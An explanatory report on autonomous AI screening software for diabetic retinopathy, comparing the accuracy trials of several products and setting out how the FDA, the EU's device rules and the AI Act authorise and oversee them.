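A study can report high imageability and still leave many participants out of its accuracy analysis. AEYE-DS returned a result for more than 99% of the people counted towards imageability, but AEYE-1's accuracy figures leave out 11% of its participants. Imageability accounts only for rejections by the software, while the accuracy analysis also needs a grade from the reading center.

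### iPredict-DR

iHealthScreen enrolled 922 people to test iPredict-DR, the newest of the four systems. Of these, 886 completed the procedures and 871 are in the main analysis. They were older than the IDx-DR participants, with a median age of 64 compared with 59. Their diabetes was also better controlled, with an average HbA1c (a blood test that reflects blood sugar over the past few months) of 7.8% compared with 9.4%. According to the FDA (2026) clearance summary, iPredict-DR flagged 184 of the 215 people with more than mild disease (85.6%) and gave a negative result to 602 of the 656 without it (91.8%). The summary gives no preset goals for either figure. It also lists ETDRS level 20 under both the positive and the negative definition, presumably by mistake, since level 20 is mild disease.

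iHealthScreen used an unusual rule for people whose reference photographs the reading center couldn't grade. It counted them as having the disease. If iPredict-DR flagged such a person, that was a correct result, and if it cleared the person, that was a missed case. The company left people out only if neither the reading center nor the software could grade them.

Counting people with unreadable reference photographs as cases probably lowers the measured sensitivity. For example, if a cataract makes the reference photographs unreadable but the software accepts its own pictures and correctly finds nothing, the analysis records a missed case in someone who may be healthy. But the rule can raise the positive predictive value, because everyone in this group whom the software flags counts as a true case. The trial's 77% positive predictive value and 25% prevalence may therefore both be slightly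 too high.

The FDA describes this same assumption as the worst case for IDx-DR. iPredict-DR scored 85.6% under this assumption, above IDx-DR's 80.7% but below IDx-DR's main result of 87.4%. Which product ranks higher therefore depends on how their makers counted a few dozen patients with unreadable images. The FDA accepted iPredict-DR as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR.

### A handheld version of IDx-DR

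Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) has also tested its software with a cheaper handheld camera, Baxter's RetinaVue 700, a combination it calls LumineticsGo. The system needs only one photograph per eye, but the camera covers less of the retina and gives lower contrast, so the company modified the algorithm. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 626 people at eight primary care sites between March and November 2023. The operators were novices with two hours of training.

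Of the 567 people in the analysis, 39% had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a high proportion that fits their average HbA1c of 10%. LumineticsGo had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%. The goal was 80% for both, and passing required ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The lower confidence limits were 76.9% and 78.4%, so LumineticsGo passed narrowly. About one in eight patients with a negative result had more than mild disease.

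The misses included 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Twelve of these 14 were classed as vision-threatening only because of macular edema and had mild retinopathy at most. The disease had not caused symptoms in any of the 14. The main reason for the misses was that the damage lay outside the area the camera photographs.

Reading-center experts using the same handheld photographs missed all 14 of those eyes and nine more. Their sensitivity for more than mild disease was 67.2% per eye, compared with 79.6% for the software. Their specificity was higher, at 99.8% compared with 88.4%, so part of the difference in sensitivity is that they flagged fewer eyes.

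The researchers also scored the software against the experts' reading of the handheld photographs alone, without the wide-field pictures and OCT scans. Its per-eye sensitivity on the same patients rose from 79.6% to 97.3%. Experts reading only the software's own photographs can't find disease that those photographs don't show. This helps to explain why a nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the graders saw the same images as the software, but only 87% in its trial.

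In the handheld trial's worst-case analysis, which counts every eye with an unreadable photograph as a mistake, sensitivity per eye is 64.5% (220 of 341 diseased eyes). These counts also seem to imply that the software flagged only 71% of the diseased eyes whose photographs it could read (220 of 311). The published 79.6% comes from a preset method that repeatedly resampled the eyes and raised the share with severe disease to match the target population. The method may be reasonable, but it appears to raise sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

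Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a less sensitive test can still find more disease if more clinics use it. They estimate the share of all cases that a system finds as

$$\text{share found} \approx s \times c \times d$$

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is the share of patients who have access to the test and *d* is the share who get a result. The desktop system has an *s* of 0.872 and a *d* of 0.961, and the handheld one has 0.815 and 0.958. The handheld system therefore finds more cases in total if it reaches at least 1.07 times as many patients.

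The arithmetic is right, and a cheap portable camera could plausibly reach 7% more people, but the formula leaves out missed cases. At the break-even point, the handheld system would wrongly clear about 50% more people with the disease than the desktop system. How much harm this does depends on whether those people would otherwise have seen an eye doctor. LumineticsGo had no FDA authorisation when the results appeared, and Retinal Physician's mid-2026 review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, does not list it as cleared.

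### Why the trials can't rank the products

The table below gives the results with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For AEYE-2 and AEYE-3, the share of people with disease is estimated from the predictive values.

| Trial | People | Share with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Goals (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 819 | 24% | 87.4% (82–93) | 89.5% (87–93) | 85%, 82.5% |
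| EyeArt, scored per eye | 655 | 14% of eyes | 94.4% (91–98) | 86.3% (84–89) | Above 90%, above 82.5% |
| AEYE-1 | 462 | 12% | 93.0% (83–97) | 91.4% (88–94) | 82%, 87% |
| AEYE-2, handheld | 317, all from AEYE-1 | About 12% | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) | 82%, 87% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | 362 | About 12% | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) | 82%, 87% |
| iPredict-DR | 871 | 25% | 85.6% (80–90) | 91.8% (89–94) | Not in the FDA summary |
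| LumineticsGo, handheld | 567 | 39% | 81.5% (at least 77) | 82.2% (at least 78) | 80%, 80% |

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues use figures like these to argue that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR, since both companies used the same desktop camera. The gap in sensitivity could be due to chance, because with only 57 diseased people in AEYE-1, two equally good systems would differ by this much about a quarter of the time. For specificity, they compare AEYE-DS's 91.4% with IDx-DR's uncorrected 89.5%. Correcting for enrichment raises IDx-DR's figure to 90.7%, which leaves a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

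Sensitivity depends on how severe the patients' disease is as well as on the software, so a larger trial wouldn't solve the problem. If a system flags 80% of people at level 35 and everyone with worse disease, its sensitivity will be 88% in a trial where 60% of the diseased people are at level 35, and 92% in a trial where 40% are. Specificity similarly depends on how many people have mild disease just below the threshold.

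EyeArt's figures also aren't comparable with the others because Eyenuk scored eyes rather than patients. A patient gets a referral if either eye is positive, so a healthy patient has two chances of a false alarm. If specificity per eye is 86.3% and mistakes in the two eyes are independent, specificity per patient is 0.863 squared, or about 74%. But the software tends to make the same mistakes in both of a person's eyes, so the true figure is probably between 74% and 86%. In the handheld trial of LumineticsGo, specificity was 88.4% per eye and 82.2% per patient. Sensitivity tends to be higher per patient than per eye, since the software needs to flag only one of two diseased eyes.

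None of these trials tested the products on the same patients against the same reference standard, so their results can't be used to rank the products. Some independent comparisons do test products this way.

### What a positive result means in different clinics

The positive predictive value was 77% for iPredict-DR and 60% for AEYE-1, mostly because the disease was more common among iPredict-DR's patients. If 12.3% of them had the disease, as in AEYE-1, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, iPredict-DR's positive predictive value would be about 59%.

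The table illustrates this for one product by applying AEYE-1's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients, first at the trial's prevalence and then at 5%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 12.3% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 123 | 50 |
| Cases found | 114 | 46 |
| Cases missed | 9 | 4 |
| False alarms | 76 | 82 |
| Positive results that are right | 60% | 36% |
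| Negative results that are right | 98.9% | 99.6% |

At the lower prevalence, the clinic refers slightly more healthy people to a specialist but finds fewer than half as many cases, so about two in three referrals are unnecessary. A negative result is more reliable, since only four of the 872 people the clinic clears have the disease.

A clinic could reach a low prevalence by screening for several years. The first round finds people with long-undiagnosed disease, who go to a specialist and leave the screening group because the systems are only for people without a diagnosis. Most cases in later rounds are new. Predictive values from a trial that enrolled high-risk people for the first time are therefore likely to be too optimistic for an established programme, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

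### Who ran the trials

The manufacturers funded or produced most of this evidence. IDx paid for the 2017 trial and Digital Diagnostics for the handheld one, and people affiliated with the company co-wrote both papers. AEYE Health staff co-wrote the AEYE-DS paper. The EyeArt trial had some support from the US National Institutes of Health, but Eyenuk did the analyses in the FDA summaries.

The trials had protections against tampering. For IDx-DR, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled, held the images and results, and did not give IDx access to them until the data were final. Contractors monitored the sites, and the reading-center graders never saw the software's results. IDx, Eyenuk and AEYE Health also registered trials publicly.

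These measures make it unlikely that a company altered results, but the manufacturers still had a large say in the trials' design, including the goals, the clinics, the exclusions and the treatment of unreadable photographs. The IDx-DR and iPredict-DR trials show that the treatment of unreadable photographs alone can change sensitivity by several percentage points. The FDA gave input on the design of both Digital Diagnostics trials, which limits the company's influence. Outsiders have limited means of checking the rest. IDx offers its trial data on reasonable request, but AEYE Health treats its data as proprietary.

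## How does the US regulator authorise these systems?

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines what its manufacturer must do before selling it. Class I covers simple products such as bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including all the autonomous retinopathy systems. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, and any new kind of device that the FDA has not yet classified.

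General controls apply to all three classes of device. The manufacturer must register with the FDA every year, list its devices, follow good manufacturing practice and label each device truthfully. For class II, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Device law excludes some software that advises clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images.

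### Granted, cleared and approved

The FDA "approves" a class III device when the company shows with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. It "clears" a device when the company shows, in a 510(k) notification, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. It "grants" De Novo requests, which are for new types of device that have no predicate but are not risky enough for class III.

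A De Novo grant lets the company sell its device and also creates a regulation for the new device type, so later companies can use the device as a predicate. IDx-DR took this route in 2018, and every system since has gone through 510(k). The FDA has therefore not approved any of them in the strict sense. Its letter clearing iPredict-DR cites a misbranding rule that prohibits companies from suggesting that clearance amounts to official approval.

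### How IDx-DR created a new device type

IDx submitted its De Novo request (DEN180001) on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later. The decision created regulation 21 CFR 886.1100, for a "retinal diagnostic software device", and the product code PIB, which the FDA uses to group similar devices.

The regulation defines this type of device as prescription software that uses an "adaptive algorithm" to evaluate eye images in screening for retinal diseases. The definition is broader than IDx-DR, since it covers any retinal disease and doesn't mention autonomy. "Adaptive" is confusing because the FDA reviewed a fixed version of the software. The word probably refers to how developers train such algorithms, and the regulation doesn't allow a product to keep learning freely once clinics are using it.

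To grant the request, the FDA had to conclude that general and special controls were enough to keep the risks acceptable. The risks listed in its decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, are false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to take usable photographs. The FDA considered false negatives the main danger but judged them unlikely, and noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find the disease. This is reasonable for patients who come back for screening, but it gives little protection to those who don't.

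### The special controls

The regulation contains six special controls that every company selling a device of this type must meet. They specify what the company must document, test and disclose, but they don't set a minimum accuracy.

The company must analyse what could go wrong with its software and fully describe the algorithm. It must explain how the camera's hardware affects performance and set minimum image specifications, such as IDx-DR's minimum of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels per photograph. It must also have a process for handling cybersecurity weaknesses and a plan for limiting the harm if part of the system fails. All four companies had to provide the FDA's most detailed level of software documentation, because a hidden flaw could lead to serious injury through a wrong or delayed result. The public gets only a summary of this documentation, so outsiders know little about how EyeArt's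 or iPredict-DR's algorithms work.

The company's clinical data must include sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each result the software can give, measured under the conditions expected in ordinary use. EyeArt reports two levels of disease, so Eyenuk had to provide these figures for each. The company must also give confidence intervals and justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.

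The rule on independence matters because a person's two eyes tend to have similar disease, so two eyes from each of 655 people provide less information than one eye from each of 1,310 people. If a study includes both eyes of every participant and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the variance of the estimate is 1 + *ρ* times what it would be if the eyes were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct confidence interval is about 22% wider than one that treats the eyes as independent. Eyenuk used a statistical method that accounts for this correlation.

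The clinical data requirement doesn't mention randomised trials or evidence that screening prevents vision loss. A system with 70% sensitivity could meet its wording, although the FDA could still refuse to clear it. The agency seems to have had some level of accuracy in mind for IDx-DR, because the decision summary attributes the trial's goals partly to "prespecified regulatory requirements". But the regulation doesn't include those goals.

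As part of the clinical data, the company must measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. iHealthScreen tested this with 50 people, three operators and two cameras of the same model. iPredict-DR's results agreed 94.7% of the time when the same operator photographed an eye twice, and 91% of the time when different operators photographed it. The study's target was only 80%, and the regulation sets no limit.

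At 91% agreement, the result for about one eye in eleven depends on who took the photographs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.6% agreement in the IDx-DR repeatability study. IDx compared results for whole patients and excluded five of its 240 sets of photographs for poor quality, while iHealthScreen compared single eyes and included "insufficient quality" as a possible result. Agreement also depends on how many participants have borderline disease.

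The company must provide a training programme on how to take and process good photographs. The regulation doesn't specify how long the training must be, so iHealthScreen could rely on much less of it than IDx. IDx's trainees also had to certify that they had successfully photographed ten people.

The company must then carry out human factors testing, which examines how the training affects the performance of the people who will use the device. IDx revised its training materials over three rounds of testing and used its main trial as the final check. Its target was for previously untrained operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of participants, and they did so for 96%. AEYE Health's usability study for its first clearance, summarised on Innolitics, was less demanding. All its users submitted images successfully and called the device easy to use. This is weaker evidence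 of performance with difficult patients, though AEYE-DS's high imageability in its trials makes up for much of that weakness.

IDx must have a protocol for changes that defines in advance how large a change to the device's specifications could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The company needs a new 510(k) before releasing any change above that level. The FDA's summaries don't give the limits.

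The FDA requires the device's label to explain how to take good photographs, what the results mean and how accurate the device was in testing, with confidence intervals and a description of the patients. The label must also warn that the device is only for its stated disease, that its screening results need follow-up, and that it doesn't treat anything. These instructions matter more than they would for assistive software, because no clinician interprets the images before the clinic acts. IDx-DR's label also warns against using the system to look for diabetes itself.

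### What substantial equivalence means

A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technology. If only the technology differs, the device is still substantially equivalent provided that the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device's intended use is broader than its indications for use. Eyenuk described EyeArt's intended use in the regulation's general terms, as evaluating eye images to screen for retinal diseases. The indications for use name the patients, the disease and the cameras. EyeArt could therefore use IDx-DR as its predicate even though EyeArt reports vision-threatening disease separately and IDx-DR doesn't.

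For iPredict-DR, the comparison went feature by feature. Both products look for more than mild retinopathy in the same kind of patient, use two 45-degree photographs of each eye and give the same three possible results. The summary also classes both as deep learning software, although systems with that label can work quite differently. The indications differ only in the camera, and iHealthScreen relied on its trial to justify that difference. Almost any competent retinopathy system would match on such general features, so the trial is the most informative part of the application.

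Equivalence does not require a direct contest, and none of the three later companies ran its product on the same patients as IDx-DR.

The predicate route also favours companies that enter the market second. According to the EyeArt summary on Innolitics, Eyenuk designed its trial to support a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. The grant to IDx in 2018 then allowed Eyenuk to file a 510(k) instead. This did not weaken Eyenuk's evidence, because it had already designed the trial for the harder route.

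### Every authorisation so far

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* listed eight authorisations as of August 24, 2026, one De Novo grant and seven clearances.

| Date | Product and company | Number | Predicate | Cameras named | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2018 | IDx-DR, IDx | DEN180001 | None (De Novo) | Topcon NW400 | First of its type |
| August 3, 2020 | EyeArt, Eyenuk | K200667 | IDx-DR (2018) | Canon CR-2 AF, CR-2 Plus AF | New product |
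| June 10, 2021 | IDx-DR, Digital Diagnostics | K203629 | IDx-DR (2018) | Topcon NW400 | Interface and workflow |
| June 17, 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3, Digital Diagnostics | K213037 | IDx-DR (2021) | Topcon NW400 | Image-quality check |
| November 10, 2022 | AEYE-DS, AEYE Health | K221183 | IDx-DR (2018) | Topcon NW400 | New product |
| June 16, 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0, Eyenuk | K223357 | EyeArt (2020) | Canon CR-2 AF, CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 | Topcon camera and image-quality check |
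| April 23, 2024 | AEYE-DS, AEYE Health | K240058 | AEYE-DS (2022) | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora | Handheld camera |
| July 2, 2026 | iPredict-DR, iHealthScreen | K253704 | IDx-DR (2021) | iCare DRSPlus | New product |

The eight authorisations name only five camera models. A clinic that owns a different camera would have to buy one of these or use the software outside its indications. The Optomed Aurora is the only handheld model of the five. Retinal Physician reported AEYE Health's announcement that its clearance for use with the Aurora was the first for a fully autonomous system on a handheld camera, and the list of authorisations supports that.

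The indications can also change in less obvious ways. In 2020, the FDA cleared EyeArt for people with no earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy, so a clinic could use it for a patient already known to have mild disease. But Eyenuk's main analysis had left out the 96 participants with any recorded history of retinopathy. The 2023 indications cover only people with no earlier diagnosis of any retinopathy, which fits the evidence better. In its summary for the FDA, Eyenuk calls the Topcon camera the main difference between the two statements and does not discuss the narrower group of patients.

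### What happens when a company changes its product

A manufacturer can make small changes without going back to the FDA if it reviews, approves and documents them. Digital Diagnostics seems to have done this at least once. Its 2021 clearance covered version 3.2.0 of the program on the clinic's computer, but in its next application the company proposed moving from version 3.3.0 to 3.5.0. Bigger changes need a new 510(k), and the evidence required depends on what has changed.

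The 2021 clearance needed no new patient data. Digital Diagnostics had added on-screen instructions, a training mode and a check that the operator had submitted the right number of photographs of each eye. According to the summary on Innolitics, the company showed in simulated use that untrained operators could still take four good photographs, and argued that the changes did not affect accuracy.

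The next update, v2.3, replaced the part of the software that decides whether photographs are good enough, a change that could affect accuracy. Digital Diagnostics ran v2.3 on stored photographs from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the results for the 850 participants with usable images and a reading-center grade.

| | Original version | v2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a result after the first photographs | 533 (62.7%) | 552 (64.9%) |
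| People with a final result | 819 (96.4%) | 809 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 87.7% (171 of 195) |
| Specificity | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 90.1% (553 of 614) |
| Sensitivity if every rejection counts as a mistake | 85.2% (173 of 203) | 84.2% (171 of 203) |

The new version looks slightly more accurate because it gave no result for more people. Among the 203 people with the disease, it flagged two fewer than the original version and missed one fewer, while the number without a result rose from five to eight. If clinics refer everyone without a result, as the label instructs, the new version sends 179 people with the disease to a specialist, only one more than the original.

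Stored photographs are a convenient but imperfect way to test a change like this. During the trial, operators stopped taking photographs once the original software accepted them. If v2.3 had been in use and rejected those photographs, the operators would have tried again, so its final imageability of 95.2% is probably too low. Reusing the same patients also carries a risk, because a company that learns how its software scored on them may choose later changes that happen to suit those patients. The risk was small here because the update replaced the quality check and did not change the disease detectors.

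A manufacturer that wants to add a camera to its system must collect new photographs. EyeArt's 2020 clearance named two Canon models, so Eyenuk needed another clearance to add the Topcon NW400, even though IDx-DR and AEYE-DS already used that camera. Eyenuk enrolled 246 people at six sites that had not supplied any of EyeArt's training data, and photographed participants with both makes of camera. EyeArt's results from the two makes agreed for 97.1% of eyes with more than mild disease and 95.0% of eyes without it.

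According to AEYE Health's summary for the FDA, the evidence for the handheld Aurora camera came from two studies, AEYE-2 and AEYE-3, although the algorithm was identical to the one already cleared. The extra testing makes sense because a handheld camera is harder to keep steady and has a different field of view. The clearance limits the Aurora to one photograph per eye, while clinics can take one or two with the Topcon.

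The FDA took 181 days to review the 2021 version of IDx-DR (510k Database, *K203629 IDx-DR*) and 269 days to review v2.3 (510k Database, *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3*). The v2.3 review took three times as long as the original De Novo review, although these counts can include time the company spends answering questions.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid some of this delay. In it, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and why the benefits will outweigh the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. The protocol in the special controls only defines when a change is big enough to need a new 510(k).

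Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2022, after five of the eight authorisations. None of the systems is known to have one. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database has "No" in the PCCP field for iPredict-DR, so its maker, iHealthScreen, will probably need a new 510(k) if it wants to add a second camera. The entry for EyeArt's first clearance also has "No", even though Eyenuk had submitted a "change protocol" for future improvements. Copies of the agency's records on 510k Database show no plan for AEYE-DS's handheld clearance either.

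### Can equivalence let standards slip?

Critics of the 510(k) route worry that small differences can add up. Suppose the FDA accepts each new product even if it is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. If each company uses the most recent product as its predicate, the fifth new product could be ten points less sensitive than the original, even though each decision seemed reasonable.

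iPredict-DR seems to fit this worry. Its sensitivity was 85.6%, compared with 87.4% for IDx-DR, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 80.3%. It would have just met IDx-DR's original goal of 85%, but two more missed cases would have put it below. It would have failed AEYE Health's stricter test, which required the lower end of the interval to be above 82%. iHealthScreen also chose its predicate, and it chose the cleared product with the lowest published sensitivity. There may be innocent reasons for this, since IDx-DR also uses two photographs per eye and gives one result per patient. But it shows that a more accurate competitor does not raise the bar for the next company.

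The difference between the two products could easily be chance. Treating the two trials as comparable, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in sensitivity is about

$$0.874 - 0.856 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.874 \times 0.126}{198} + \frac{0.856 \times 0.144}{215}} \approx 0.018 \pm 0.066$$

iPredict-DR could therefore be about eight points less sensitive than IDx-DR or about five points more sensitive. The data don't show that it is worse, but they also don't rule out a meaningful drop. Ruling out a drop of five points with separate groups of patients would take roughly 700 people with the disease for each product, more than three times as many as either trial had. Testing both products on the same patients would take fewer.

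Most of the apparent decline from IDx-DR to iPredict-DR disappears when both are scored the same way. iHealthScreen counted people with unreadable reference photographs as cases, and IDx-DR scored only 80.7% on that assumption. The clearance summary gives this way of counting as a reason to accept iPredict-DR as equivalent. The trials enrolled different people, so the comparison doesn't show that iPredict-DR is better.

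Each newer system is effectively one step from the original IDx-DR. Eyenuk and AEYE Health used the 2018 version as their predicate, and iHealthScreen compared iPredict-DR with the 2021 version, whose changes were not supposed to affect accuracy. Each company also ran a new trial against expert graders, which many 510(k) applicants don't have to do. iPredict-DR's specificity, 91.8%, was higher than IDx-DR's, so its lower sensitivity may partly reflect a different threshold.

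There are still signs that the FDA's standard is flexible. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS's optional two-photograph mode although it missed the company's own specificity goal. AEYE Health argued that slightly higher sensitivity justified the extra referrals. Clearing the mode was sensible, since its specificity still comfortably exceeded IDx-DR's goal of 82.5%. LumineticsGo, the handheld version of IDx-DR, is a clearer example, because its goals, though not its formal statistical limits, were lower than IDx-DR's. If the FDA clears it on its measured sensitivity of 81.5%, the class will include a less sensitive system.

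The record so far doesn't show a steady decline, but nothing in the regulation would prevent one. A published minimum would prevent it, as would a requirement to test each new product and the original on the same patients. However, a fixed minimum could keep out a cheap device that finds more disease overall, and a joint test would need access to a competitor's software.

### Duties after the sale

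After clearance, manufacturers must keep a quality system that covers design, faulty products and corrective action, and put a unique identifier on each device. They must also report to the FDA when they learn that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could do so if it happened again. None of the special controls requires manufacturers to keep measuring accuracy in the clinics that buy the system.

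A May 30, 2026 copy of the FDA's *TPLC* page, which collects a device type's records over its life cycle, showed one adverse event report and no recalls. The page omits EyeArt's first clearance, from August 2020, so it probably covers only about five years.

One report in five years is weak evidence that the systems rarely make mistakes. If clinics tested 10,000 people and 500 had more than mild disease, a system with AEYE-1's sensitivity would miss about 35 of the 500. Those patients would usually feel fine, and a specialist who found the disease a year or more later might not connect it to the earlier test. Even if the specialist did, a missed case within the error rate on the label may not count as a malfunction. Hospitals must report serious injuries linked to devices, but doctors' offices, where many of these tests take place, do not have to.

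The only report, from 2025, is coded for raised eye pressure and glaucoma. A patient with a negative result may have turned out to have glaucoma, which these systems don't look for. Or dilating drops may have caused a sudden rise in pressure, a rare but known side effect in people whose eyes drain poorly. The codes don't distinguish between these explanations, and an adverse event report doesn't establish that the device caused the problem.

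## How do Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries regulate them?

In the European Union, private organisations review medical devices, rather than a central agency like the FDA, and the public sees little of the evidence behind each decision. The United Kingdom accepts products that have passed a European review, but the decision to use them in its four national screening programmes is separate. Only Scotland's programme uses automated grading.

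### How a system gets a CE mark

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the EU. The mark means that the device meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021.

The company first defines the device's intended purpose, meaning what the software does, which patients it is for and who will use it. This is similar to the indications for use in the United States. Whether the software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. Software that looks for disease in retinal photographs does, unlike software that only stores them.

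The intended purpose then determines the risk class, which runs from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, which covers software, a program that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if the harm could be irreversible or fatal. Rule 11 has no criterion for whether a clinician checks the result, so an autonomous system and an assistive one can fall in the same class.

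According to *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, IDx-DR is in class IIa, which allows clinics to use it without a clinician verifying its results. A strict reading of the rules could support class III, because retinopathy can cause permanent blindness. The most likely justification for the lower class is the FDA's 2018 argument that the disease progresses slowly.

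Manufacturers certify their own class I devices, but a notified body has to assess devices in class IIa and above. Notified bodies are private organisations appointed by national authorities, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. MedTech Dive reports that the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices in October 2025. For a class IIa device, the notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation for a sample of its products. A company that makes only a retinopathy system can expect the sample to include it.

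The company must also support its claims with a clinical evaluation, which can combine published studies, its own trials and data on an equivalent device. The MDR has no requirements specific to retinal software, whereas the FDA has six special controls for it. A company doesn't have to report predictive values or measure how much results vary between operators unless its notified body asks it to. Two notified bodies could therefore reasonably expect different evidence for similar products.

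Relying on a competitor's evidence is harder in the EU than in the United States. A company there needs "sufficient access" to the data on the equivalent device, and a competitor has little reason to provide it. In the United States, iHealthScreen could use IDx-DR as its predicate without help from Digital Diagnostics.

The EU requires more of manufacturers after a device is sold than the FDA's special controls do. The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data on its device, report serious incidents to national authorities and, for class IIa devices, update a safety report at least every two years. The notified body audits the company every year, and the certificate lasts at most five years. In principle, these requirements fill the main gap in the American rules. But neither the clinical follow-up nor the safety reports on a class IIa device have to be public, so outsiders can't tell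 how well companies meet the requirements.

Little of the original evidence is public either. In 2021, *Analysis and Comparison* pointed out that the EU had no public register of devices and that the information companies sent to notified bodies was often confidential. Since May 2026, companies have had to register new devices in Eudamed, the EU's device database, where clinics can look up a product's class and certificate. However, the MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a clinic comparing two class IIa retinopathy systems may have to rely on journal articles and whatever the companies choose to tell it.

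### The systems with a CE mark

Grzybowski and Jin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, counted 13 autonomous or semi-autonomous systems with CE certification in October 2025. At the time, three companies had a product cleared in the United States, and two of those products, IDx-DR and EyeArt, were among the 13. The others included Retmarker DR from Portugal, RetCAD from the Netherlands, SELENA+ from Singapore and Medios AI from India.

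Thirteen is probably an undercount. An evaluation in England tested eight CE-marked systems, and three of them (DRISTi, EyeCheckup AI and one from NEC) are missing from Grzybowski and Jin's list. So is Google's ARDA, which *Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers* lists among the products on the EU market. Some of these may no longer be on sale in the EU, but this has been difficult to check without a complete public register.

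The systems also differ in risk class. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the Korean company VUNO's retinal software as class IIa, but DRISTi and the system that Scotland uses as class I. The Scottish system got its CE mark in 2012, when an older EU directive put much diagnostic software in class I, which let makers certify it themselves. DRISTi is probably in class I for the same reason. The MDR would put such software in class IIa or higher, but devices certified under the old rules can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028 if they meet certain conditions. Until then, a CE mark on a retinopathy system doesn't always mean that an outside body has assessed it.

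Grzybowski and Jin found the published evidence uneven. Some systems had multicenter or prospective studies, while others relied mainly on stored photographs. Sensitivity and specificity for referable disease were generally within the range regulators expect. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was lower, averaging about 80%, and fewer companies reported it.

Grzybowski and Jin attribute much of this weakness to using flat photographs without OCT. The LumineticsGo trial supports that explanation, since most of the vision-threatening eyes the system missed had edema but little retinopathy. The average is not very informative because the studies differed in their patients and methods, and Grzybowski and Jin didn't try to combine or rank them. They also found little published evidence about how the systems fit into clinics or how companies meet the MDR's monitoring duties.

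### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, applies in addition to the MDR. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws, including the MDR. Retinopathy software in class IIa or above therefore counts as high-risk, while class I software that its maker certifies does not. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group of national device authorities, confirms that a device can fall under both laws and that one notified body can assess it against both. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

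Several of the high-risk duties overlap with the MDR, including risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. Others go further than the MDR. The data used to train and test the system must be sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on, and the company must check that data for biases. The system must keep automatic logs. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, which would give clinics a figure that the MDR doesn't require companies to publish. Clinics also have duties, such as monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

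The rule on representative data could be hard to meet in this field. Retinal Physician reports that fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include patient demographics, and that nearly half of the world's population has no representative imaging data. A company that trained its software on datasets without demographics may struggle to show which patients they represent.

The Act also requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, and the person responsible must be able to disregard or override a result. For example, a nurse could refer a patient with blurred vision despite a negative result. The wording doesn't require a person to check every photograph, so software that works without a clinician reading the images may be able to comply. How strictly authorities will apply the requirement is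 uncertain because it hasn't taken effect yet.

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were late. The new date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on sale by then have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. All 13 systems could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years, and their makers have a reason to put off major updates. The MDR still applies to the systems.

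The Omnibus also lets the European Commission waive individual AI Act requirements for certain products where the law covering those products already provides equivalent protection. The Commission could remove some of the overlap with the MDR this way, but it must not lower protection.

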